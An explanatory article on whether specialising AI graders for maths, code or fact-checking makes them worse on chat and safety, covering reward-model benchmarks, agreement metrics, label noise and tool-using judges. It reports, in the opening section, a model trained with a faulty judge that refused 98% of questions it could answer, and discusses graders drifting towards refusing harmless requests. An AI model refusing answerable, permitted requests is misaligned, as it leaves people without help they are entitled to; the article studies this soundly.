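# Do domain-specific improvements to AI graders make them worse elsewhere? Out-of-domain regression in reward-model benchmarks

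## What a grader is and what it means for it to get worse elsewhere

A grader is an AI system that scores or ranks a language model's responses. The two main kinds are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. Developers train a reward model on human or automatic preferences to give any response a numerical score. An LLM judge is an LLM that developers prompt to pick the better response or rate a single one.

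Developers often improve a grader for one kind of task, such as fact-checking, programming or mathematics. That kind of task is the target domain. The same grader usually also assesses other material, including everyday conversation and requests that a model should refuse. This material is out-of-domain because developers didn't design the change for it, and the grader may handle it better, worse or the same as before.

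### What developers use graders for

The most consequential use of a grader is in reinforcement learning. A language model, called the policy model, writes responses, the grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simple program can score a sum with a known answer. No such program exists for open-ended helpfulness, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives this as the reason its developers trained a judge.

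A grader can also choose among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N candidates, the grader scores each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights. Developers use the same ranking to select the best candidates as examples for a later round of training. Graders also compare the responses of two models to help decide which model is better.

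A few grading errors can make a model refuse many questions it could answer. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain, using rewards from LLM judges. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with it refused 98% of new questions of that type, although it answered 94% of them correctly once Yue blocked the reply "I don't know". Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

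### Preference pairs and agreement

Researchers test graders on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as better. The literature calls that response "chosen" and the other "rejected". In one example from Malik and colleagues, the prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response says it is acute and scalene, while a rejected one calls it obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. In another example, a user asks for instructions for making a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected one is a cheerful step-by-step guide.

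The labels can come from people who read both responses and pick one. Researchers can also build pairs so that the label is known in advance, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did with 22,000 pairs in *J1*. For mathematics, they used a solution with the wrong final answer as the rejected response. For chat, they had a language model write a slightly distorted version of the user's request and used its fluent answer to that version.

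Agreement, also called accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the grader picks the response labelled as better. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) used this measure for RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. The grader scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as correct if the response labelled as better gets the higher score. A grader that does this on 80 of 100 chat pairs has 80% agreement on chat, while random guessing would give about 50%.

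How well agreement measures a grader depends on the quality of the labels. Lambert and colleagues note that on older sets of human preferences, graders reach at most 60 to 70% agreement, because the people who labelled the pairs disagreed with one another. On such a set, a grader could become a better judge of quality and still agree with the labels less often.

### A reward model's score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern version in a few lines. Each response has a hidden strength p, and the probability that A wins against B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

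P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a small layer that produces one number, r. They then adjust the weights so that the labels in the training data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

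loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the model gives it an 88% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs the model gets badly wrong dominate the training.

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses this point for readers who might treat a reward as a confidence level. The loss is averaged only over the training pairs, so if they all concern code, it doesn't measure changes in the scores of chat responses. Agreement depends only on which score is higher. If the lead in a chat pair shrinks from 2 points to 0.1, the pair is still a win and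 the benchmark shows no change, even though the scores now separate the two responses much less clearly.

### An LLM judge's verdict

An LLM judge needs no special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, ignore the order and length of the responses, and finish with a letter for the first response, the second or a tie. A reader can inspect the explanation. A reward model is cheaper to run, but it doesn't explain why it prefers one response, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

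The two kinds overlap. Developers now train many LLM judges on preference pairs, and some call the result a generative reward model. *GRAM* (2025) describes a version that reads both responses together and predicts the label of the better one.

A pairwise judge, which reads both responses together, may change its verdict when the two swap places, a fault known as position bias. For two of their benchmarks, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25% under that rule, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary agreement rates. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that rates one response at a time from 0 to 10, so order cannot affect its ratings.

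### Four ways to specialise a grader

A new prompt can be enough to improve a grader in a target domain. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a more elaborate prompt and answer format raised GPT-4o's agreement on long factual responses from 63% to 78%. External tools give the grader evidence such as search results or program output, as in the evaluation agent that the same researchers built. Further training adjusts the grader's weights using examples from the target domain, and *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes doing this with as few as 200 to 500 human-labelled samples. Merging combines the weights of a general grader with those of a model specialised in the target domain, for instance by averaging them.

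A prompt or a tool does not change a grader's weights, and a developer can remove it for any response where it does not help. Training a grader or merging it with another model changes the weights it also uses to grade chat and safety responses.

### A domain gap is not a regression

People often say that a grader "does not generalise" to describe two different findings. A domain gap means that the grader is better in one domain than in another, such as better at mathematics than at chat. A regression means that the grader has become worse in a domain, such as chat, than the baseline grader, which is the same grader before the change.

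Three invented graders show how far the two can come apart. The figures are agreement in per cent.

| Grader | Maths before | Maths after | Chat before | Chat after | Gap after the change | Regression on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 20 points | none |
| B | 75 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 points | 10 points |
| C | 75 | 90 | 95 | 90 | none | 5 points |

Someone who tested only the finished graders could not tell A from B, and would probably prefer C without noticing that it had become worse at something.

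Published tables show many gaps between a grader's scores on different kinds of tasks. Lambert and colleagues report that the reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs and 57.2% on deliberately tricky ones. The strongest model in Malik and colleagues' table scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions. These gaps exist partly because some pairs are harder than others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset, tested them on others, and found that a model could be highly accurate on the first dataset and much less accurate on the others. None of these comparisons shows that a grader lost an ability it once had.

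A controlled experiment by Malik and colleagues comes closer. They trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu scored 74.3% on factual accuracy and 71.3% on staying on topic. With Skywork, the scores were 62.9% and 93.7%. Training on both gave 73.3% and 88.9%. The choice of data therefore affects what a grader is good at, and combining the collections kept most of the higher score on each skill. But neither of the first two models is an earlier version of the other, so the experiment does not measure a regression.

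Only a before-and-after comparison on the same pairs does that, and it can also show changes in individual verdicts that the average hides. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an item a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Take the 100 chat pairs again, with 80 correct before the change. Suppose that afterwards the grader gets 6 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. Agreement falls from 80% to 78%, a regression of two points, but ten verdicts have changed. Papers use different denominators for the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all items, which gives 6% here, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right, which gives 7.5%.

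Some flips come from guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) estimates how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With two options, the expected share of pairs lost by chance is the error rate before the change times the error rate after it, here 0.20 × 0.22, or about 4.4 pairs in 100. That would explain most of the six losses. But the estimate also assumes that guesses before and after are independent. A lightly modified grader will probably repeat many of its old guesses, so the true number of chance flips may be lower.

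### Two opposing expectations

One expectation is that a narrow change reduces a model's general ability. This expectation usually rests on catastrophic forgetting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces error on the new task, without accounting for the old task, and so may overwrite the weights that supported the old task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on a single task had become a "task-specific classifier", overfitted to its training data.

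The opposite expectation is that learning to check correctness improves judgement in every domain. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a right-or-wrong signal contains nothing specific to mathematics, so a judge that learns from it should acquire a skill that transfers. The paper cites JudgeRLVR, a judge that Duo and colleagues trained only on mathematics, which did better on code, logic and general reasoning than judges with domain-specific rewards. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports a similar effect for a reward model trained only on code. On the benchmark RM-Bench, it scored higher than the general reward model SkyworkRM-8B on code (76.9% against 73.6%), and also on chat (83.0% against 80.6%) and mathematics (79.9% against 75.0%).

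Evidence from language models in general supports neither expectation in its strong form. Harmon and colleagues compared general models with versions trained extensively further on code or mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate, and lower in larger models, which is milder than the idea of overwritten weights suggests. But getting better at code or mathematics rarely improved performance on other tasks. These models were answering questions, however, and a grader's job is easier in one respect because it only has to tell a better answer from a worse one.

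Whether a grader gets worse outside its domain depends largely on the criteria behind the out-of-domain labels. A grader that has become better at finding mistakes should improve on pairs where the rejected chat response contains a mistake or answers the wrong question. But in the tattoo-gun pair, the rejected guide may be accurate in every detail, so a grader that has learned to look for accuracy could come to prefer it to the refusal.

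## How reward-model benchmarks measure a drop outside the target domain

To measure a regression, researchers need preference pairs from outside the target domain. They usually take these from a public benchmark that covers several kinds of task, rather than writing their own. They leave out the parts that match the target domain and compare the changed grader with the baseline grader on the rest. The regressions they can detect therefore depend on how the benchmark's creators built and labelled it.

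### The four sections of RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four main sections (the paper's appendix gives 2,958, which is probably a mistake). Lambert and colleagues took most of the material from older tests of language models, arranged it in pairs and checked it by hand.

The Chat section has 358 pairs of responses to ordinary requests. In 290 of them, both responses come from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended prompts with answers from many models, and the stronger model's response is labelled as better. The easiest 100 pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Another 95 use two models whose answers have nearly the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters, so that length is of little help in identifying the better response. The remaining 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had rated answers from 1 to 10. In these pairs, the response labelled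 as better has a rating of 9 or 10, and the other has a rating of 5 or less.

Chat Hard has 456 pairs, of which 37 come from MT-Bench and have similar ratings. The other 419 come from LLMBar, a test set that includes many pairs meant to fool LLM judges. In LLMBar's largest subset, the rejected response may be fluent and well organised, and is wrong only because it answers a different but closely related instruction. Starling-RM-34B picked the right response in 91.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 31.3% of the pairs in that LLMBar subset.

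The Safety section has 740 pairs and tests whether a grader is too compliant or too cautious. In 490 pairs, the prompt asks for something dangerous or offensive, and the label favours a refusal or another harmless answer. In the other 250, the prompt is innocent but contains an alarming word, and the label favours the helpful answer. A grader that always preferred the more cautious response would score 66% on the whole section, and one that always preferred compliance would score 34%.

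The Reasoning category has 1,431 pairs. Of these, 984 cover 164 programming problems in each of six languages, and each contains a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by only a token or two. The other 447 each contain a reference solution to a mathematics problem and a wrong solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

### How a fall disappears in an average

Within most sections every pair counts equally, so large subsets dominate. Reasoning is an exception. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight there, so one mathematics pair counts about 2.2 times as much as one code pair. They also include a fifth section, Prior Sets, which consists of older collections of human preferences, and give it half weight because the labels are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. The overall score is

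(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

A fall of 9 points in one main section therefore lowers the overall score by only 2 points, and gains in other sections can offset that drop. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr are an example. Researchers can use such a model as a grader by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each response. According to Lambert and colleagues, the two versions differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data. The figures are in per cent.

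| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr alpha | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 73.4 |
| Zephyr beta | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| Difference | +3.7 | +0.2 | −13.3 | +2.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 |

The decline is small in the last column but large in the Safety column. Lambert and colleagues link the Safety decline to the removal of refusals from the training data.

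Even the Safety score is an average over different abilities. Agreement on dangerous requests falls from 48% for alpha to 30% for beta, the later version, and on offensive requests from 58% to 32%. On innocent prompts with alarming words, agreement rises slightly, from 96.8% to 97.6%. These changes occur because beta leans further towards compliance.

A reward model can get a good section score even when it lacks one of the abilities the section tests. For example, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost has a Safety score of 81.8%. It scores at least 99% on three of the four subsets where the cautious response is right, but only 35.2% on the innocent prompts. Weighting its five subset scores by their numbers of pairs gives 73.5%, so the published average seems to use different weights. The subset scores are therefore a better starting point for measuring a regression on Safety.

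### The out-of-domain test of 1,554 pairs

Findeis and colleagues gave their grader tools for checking facts, running code and verifying mathematics. To see whether the tools made the grader worse elsewhere, they used the 1,554 pairs in the Chat (358), Chat Hard (456) and Safety (740) sections, leaving out Reasoning. They did not expect the tools to improve agreement on these pairs and aimed only to keep any regression small.

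Safety makes up 48% of this test, Chat Hard 29% and Chat 23%, so the combined score reflects safety more than its use as a general check suggests. A 2-point fall in that score is a net loss of about 31 pairs. Agreement would fall by 4 points in Safety if all 31 were there, or by almost 9 in Chat. The fall in one section could be larger still if another section improved.

A section classed as out-of-domain by its purpose may also contain pairs from the target domain. The Chat section, for example, includes a prompt to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph, and a code tool could well help with that. Which sections are out-of-domain depends on the change being tested. For a tool that detects harmful requests, Safety would be the target domain and Reasoning would be out-of-domain.

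### Human preferences and labels fixed by construction

RewardBench combines labels that record people's choices with labels that follow from how the researchers built the pair, as when they matched a correct program with a buggy one. Refusing a dangerous request counts as correct because the researchers adopted that rule.

In RewardBench, "agreement with human preferences" accurately describes only the Prior Sets, most of which record people's choices between responses. Lambert and colleagues list the lack of human preference data as a limitation. The labels for the 1,554 out-of-domain pairs come from five kinds of sources.

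| What decides the label | Part of RewardBench | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about when to refuse and when to answer | Safety | 740 |
| A rejected response that misses the instruction | LLMBar, adversarial subsets | 319 |
| The stronger of two models wrote the response | AlpacaEval | 290 |
| GPT-4 gave the response a higher rating | MT-Bench | 105 |
| A preference from older tests, checked again by hand | LLMBar Natural | 100 |

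People checked these pairs, but mostly to see whether the label was defensible. In the closest MT-Bench pairs, where the responses differed mainly in style, they kept GPT-4's ranking if they could see some reason for it.

An experiment by Findeis and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. They had a language model write two factual answers to each of 100 prompts and put one to three false details into one of the answers. Three people compared the answers. They called 18% of the comparisons a tie, and in the rest they picked the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time. A grader that matched every constructed label would therefore have disagreed with these people in almost a quarter of the comparisons they decided. That disagreement is welcome to someone who wants accurate answers, but it also means that agreement with constructed labels is weak evidence of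 which answers people would like.

The labels in RewardBench's Safety category reflect a policy about which prompts a model should refuse. Lambert and colleagues followed the original test for exaggerated caution, which treats questions about violence in a fictional story as harmless. A company that runs a service for children might want its model to refuse such questions. If its grader came to prefer those refusals, its score on these prompts would fall even though the company considered the change an improvement.

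In their survey of reward-model benchmarks, Malik and colleagues list one part of Preference Proxy Evaluations that uses new prompts from people and measures agreement with human preferences. They based the labels in their own benchmark on correctness, because preferences are subjective and a developer might not want to optimise for them. A developer who cares about both correctness and preference would need both kinds of test.

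### RM-Bench separates content from style

When the better response comes from a stronger model, it often differs in other ways too, such as being longer or better formatted, and a grader can score well by rewarding those features. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tried to remove this shortcut by having GPT-4o write both responses for chat, code and mathematics.

They prepared the pairs differently in each domain:

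- For chat, they made GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. The table of the dataset lists 129 such prompts, although the text says 183.
- For code (228 prompts) and mathematics (529), they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. Unit tests or the known answer decided which was which.
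- For safety (441), they used 284 harmful prompts and 157 that only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing each version of the good response with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the good response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the bad response does.

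The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. The model therefore got the normal comparison, between the two short sentences, right by 0.01 points, but got the hard comparison, between the short correct sentence and the longer false one, wrong.

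This division can show a change that the average hides. In Liu and colleagues' results, BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 averages 64.9% and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averages 64.8%. BTRM scores 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, so it strongly favours elaborate answers. SOLAR scores 57.5% and 69.4%, so it tends to favour plain ones. If further training changed a grader's scores from BTRM's to SOLAR's, its average would fall by only a tenth of a point. The original RewardBench does not match answers by style, so it could not separate this change in style preference from a change in judgement.

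The best average in October 2024 was 70.1%, from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, with 28.4% on the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code. Graders have improved a good deal since then. The highest scores among the 20 leading models of 2024 were 78.6% on chat, 71.4% on mathematics and 59.4% on code. The code-trained reward model in *CodeScaler* scored higher in all three domains in 2026, as shown in the previous section.

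Every rejected response in RM-Bench's chat pairs contains a factual error, which limits their use as a test for regressions. For a grader with a fact-checking tool, these pairs belong to the target domain despite the "chat" label. For the same reason, CodeScaler's gain on chat shows that training on code helped the model recognise false statements in conversation, but not that it became better at judging tone or helpfulness. RM-Bench also draws on some of the same sources as RewardBench, including AlpacaEval, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

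### RewardBench 2 adds new skills and three wrong answers

About 70% of the prompts in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 come from real chatbot conversations that had not appeared in earlier public tests. The counts for the six domains add up to 1,865 prompts, although the text also gives 1,876.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the researchers settled the label |
|---|---|---|---|
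| Factuality | 475 | A false statement | Two LLMs had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | A majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies when it should not | GPT-4o applied written criteria |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly altered prompt | The construction fixed the label, and people checked the method |
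| Ties | 102 | It is not among several correct answers | People checked the answers |

The Precise Instruction Following and Ties subsets test abilities that the first RewardBench largely misses. The Factuality subset tests for false statements more directly than the older Chat pairs, where a strong and a weak model's answers also differ in many other ways.

In every RewardBench 2 subset except Ties, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. The grader gets credit only if it ranks the good response first, so guessing gives 25%. This format makes small losses more visible. If a grader ranked the good response above any given bad one 90% of the time, and the three results were independent, it would rank the good response first in 0.9³ = 73% of cases. If its pairwise success fell by 2 points to 88%, that figure would fall by almost 5 points to 68%. The true effect is probably smaller,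 because all three comparisons involve the same good response and so are not independent. Either way, a drop on RewardBench 2 is not directly comparable with a drop on the first version.

Ties takes account of the distances between scores, which ordinary agreement ignores. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so seven answers are correct. A good grader should score all seven above any wrong answer and give them similar scores. Malik and colleagues therefore combine two checks. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. If a grader gives "red", "green" and "blue" scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 and all the wrong answers 1.0, it passes both checks. If further training raises "red" to 6.0, it still passes the first but fails the second. Agreement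 on ordinary preference pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, would not change.

RewardBench 2 is less informative about excessive refusal than its predecessor. Each Safety prompt comes with one response that correctly declines and three that comply, so a grader that had started to favour refusals everywhere would score very well on these prompts. The 250 harmless prompts in the first RewardBench, or the 157 in RM-Bench, would reveal this bias. A developer worried about excessive caution should therefore keep using one of the older tests.

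Graders that did well on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the second. In the table published with the second version's release in mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, at 77.2%. The table's best scores by domain were 97.6% on Focus and 96.9% on Safety, but only 55.3% on Precise Instruction Following. The 66.3% quoted for that domain in the previous section is well above this, and graders based on the stronger models of 2026 probably score higher still. The average weights all six domains equally, so a 12-point drop in one lowers it by 2 points.

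### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when graders already score so high that it can show little further improvement. Findeis and colleagues found that a simple GPT-4o judge scored above 97% on each of RewardBench's six code subsets, which leaves at most five pairs to gain in each language, and above 90% on the mathematics pairs. Some reward models also score this high on chat. For example, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4%, or all but two of the 358 pairs.

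Saturation is less of a problem when detecting a loss, since a score of 99% has plenty of room to fall. Findeis and colleagues deliberately used a saturated set of short factual questions to look for regressions. But easy pairs only reveal the loss of basic abilities. A grader might become much worse at choosing between two good answers and still rank GPT-4 Turbo's answers above Alpaca 7B's.

Random reversals also lower a high starting score more than a low one, so harmless randomness can look like damage. Suppose a change to a grader reverses 3% of its verdicts at random. If the grader started at 97% agreement, nearly all the reversed verdicts were correct, and agreement falls by 2.8 points. If it started at 70%, about 30% of the reversed verdicts were wrong and become right, so agreement falls by only 1.2 points. Researchers should account for starting scores when they compare regressions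 across sections.

### Doubtful labels

Checking by hand did not remove every error from RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues print the word-counting prompt as an example of a pair they kept. It asks how often "Amazon", "river" and "you" occur in a paragraph. The chosen response gives the count for "Amazon" as two and the rejected response gives it as one, but the correct count is seven. A grader that ran a program to count the words would find both responses wrong and might well pick either.

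If wrong labels had nothing to do with the change in the grader, they would only shrink the measured effect. Let a be the share of pairs on which the grader picks the truly better response, and e the share of labels that are wrong. Then

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a fraction e of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the measured change in a grader's accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% wrong labels, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 9.

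The problem is more serious when the change helps the grader notice errors that the labellers missed. Findeis and colleagues found a small case of this in a difficult mathematics test they made from 116 problems that GPT-4o had apparently failed. They later discovered that the reference answers to two of the problems were wrong. Their graders with tools consistently preferred the correct answers and lost credit for it, while the graders without tools sometimes picked the wrong reference answers and gained credit. The effect was less than 2 points, but it counted against the better graders. Selecting problems that a strong model fails tends to collect mistakes in the answer key, because a correct answer to a wrongly labelled problem counts as a failure.

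Similarly, a grader with a search tool may reject the response labelled as better in a chat pair if that response contains a false statement that nobody noticed. To tell this apart from a real regression, someone has to read the pairs on which the verdict changed.

### Training data that overlaps the test

Public test data can end up in a grader's training data, as Lambert and colleagues warned for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench tracked each other fairly closely among reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely among models from other developers. They took the difference as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first version. To reduce the risk in their own benchmark, they compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap.

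Memorised test pairs can distort a before-and-after comparison. If the baseline grader has memorised some of them, its first score is too high. Training on code may then erase the memorised answers, and the benchmark will show a regression even though the grader judges new chat responses as well as before. If the new training data overlaps with the test pairs, the second score is too high, which can hide a real loss. Adding a tool or changing a prompt does not change the weights, so it does not affect what the grader has memorised.

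### Testing graders on the pairs they disagree about

A fixed benchmark contains many pairs that two good graders both get right, and these pairs don't help compare the two. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked instead for the pairs on which graders disagree most. They drew 1,000 prompts from a collection based on six public benchmarks, after rewriting the prompts to make memorised answers less useful. Five language models responded to each prompt, and ten reward models scored all the responses.

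Because reward models use different scales, Luo and colleagues converted each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1. For two reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

| [s_A(first) − s_A(second)] − [s_B(first) − s_B(second)] |.

If reward model A prefers the first response by 0.6 and reward model B prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. Ten reward models form 45 matches, and for each match the researchers kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy, 450 in all. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which response in each pair was better.

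The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, despite ranking much higher on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well such a model performs on unfamiliar material.

A model can score 24.9% here and still be right about most ordinary pairs, because the test uses pairs on which two graders disagree. The judge can agree with only one of them, so the ten agreement rates average about 50%. The conversion to a common scale may also affect the result. If a reward model once gave an extremely low score, its other scores end up close together and its preferences look weak. The selected pairs will then mostly be ones on which its opponent's preference is strong, which probably favours the opponent.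 Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, so the ranking measures agreement with one LLM rather than with people.

Even so, a developer could adapt the method to look for regressions with fewer human labels. When the old and new versions of a grader give the same verdict on a pair, that pair's label cannot affect the difference between their agreement rates. The developer could run both versions on 10,000 unlabelled chat pairs from real use, rather than from a public test, and ask people which response they prefer only where the verdicts differ. If there were 300 such pairs, and people sided with the old version on 180 and the new one on 120, agreement would have fallen by 60 pairs in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points. This calculation requires labels for all the changed verdicts or a random sample of them. Luo and colleagues selected the most extreme disagreements, which are useful for finding faults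 but cannot show how common they are.

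## Adding fact-checking, code and maths tools behind a domain check

An LLM judge that only reads two responses can overlook a wrong date, or a bug that appears only when the program runs. Findeis and colleagues gave judges web search and code execution to catch such errors. They also tested the judges on the same chat and safety pairs with and without the tools, so the study measures whether adding tools made judging worse in those domains, not just how performance differs between domains.

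A domain check is meant to prevent regressions. An LLM first decides whether any of the tools suits the responses. If none does, the baseline grader gives the verdict, so a perfect check would leave agreement on chat and safety unchanged. In the experiments, the tools ran on about a quarter of the chat and safety pairs, and agreement fell by at most about 2 points. The largest loss, up to 9 points, occurred on simple programming problems.

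### From two responses to a verdict

One test prompt asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers are fluent, but one gives the tower nine storeys and the other, which is labelled as better, gives it eight.

The grader with tools, which Findeis and colleagues call an evaluation agent, starts with the domain check. An LLM reads each response separately, along with the prompt, and answers questions about it. For the fact-checking tool, it says whether the response contains facts that a web search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, whether it solves a maths problem and whether it gives a word count. It also rates from 0 to 5 how confident it is that a search would help identify the better response. For the code tool, it says whether the text might benefit from running code, and for the maths tool, whether the text involves maths or arithmetic that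 may need careful checking.

The agent then runs each suitable tool once per response. The fact-checking tool is adapted from the Search Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024). An LLM splits the response into separate facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It runs up to three web searches per fact by default and decides whether the results support the fact. The output is a list of facts, each with a green tick or a red cross. In the Pisa example, the claim about nine storeys should get a cross.

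The fact-checking tool depends on many separate LLM judgements, so its error rate may be higher than that of the other tools, as Findeis (2026) notes in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. If a response contains 20 true facts and the tool has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence against a response, though the final verdict can still be right because the tool will probably reject true facts in the other response too.

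For code, the agent uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which lets an LLM write and run programs. The LLM can write tests for the response's code, run them and draw a conclusion, and only the last conclusion is used in the final decision. The maths tool uses the same interpreter, with an instruction to act as a tutor and check the answer by running code. Findeis and colleagues made it a separate tool because the general code tool had not worked well on maths in early tests.

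In the last step, an LLM receives the prompt, both responses and all the tool output, then writes a short justification and picks one response. Its grading prompt is worded differently from the baseline grader's, so a gain or loss on pairs where tools run could come from the tool output or from the new wording.

When a tool suits only one of the two responses, the agent effectively chooses at random, with equal odds, between returning to the baseline grader and continuing with the tools.

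Findeis and colleagues added this agent to four baseline graders. Two get a simple prompt to pick the better text, one using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4o. The third is the standard AlpacaEval 2.0 grader, which uses GPT-4-Turbo. The fourth, from the ArenaHard benchmark, uses GPT-4o with a much longer prompt, which includes an instruction to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Most results are averages over five runs.

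To save compute, the researchers reused the same agent runs with different baseline graders, changing only the verdicts for pairs where the agent fell back on the baseline. This rarely happened in the target domains, so agents built on the same model are almost the same grader there, even with different baselines. Differences in how much they improve on the baseline mostly reflect how good that baseline was.

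### Gains in the target domains

The table gives agreement in per cent, with and without the tools.

| Test | Pairs | Baseline grader | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 100 | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| LongFact | 100 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78 | 80 |
| APPS, competition programming | 310 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| APPS | 310 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38 | 72 |
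| RewardMATH | 483 | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| RewardMATH | 483 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9 | 92.6 |

On LongFact, the longer ArenaHard prompt raised agreement by 15 points over the simple prompt, and the tools added only 2 more, or two pairs out of 100. A developer who compared the agent only with the simple prompt would credit the tools with the whole gain, though a better prompt could have provided most of it. Findeis and colleagues recommend trying simpler changes before adding tools, which cost more and make the grader more complicated.

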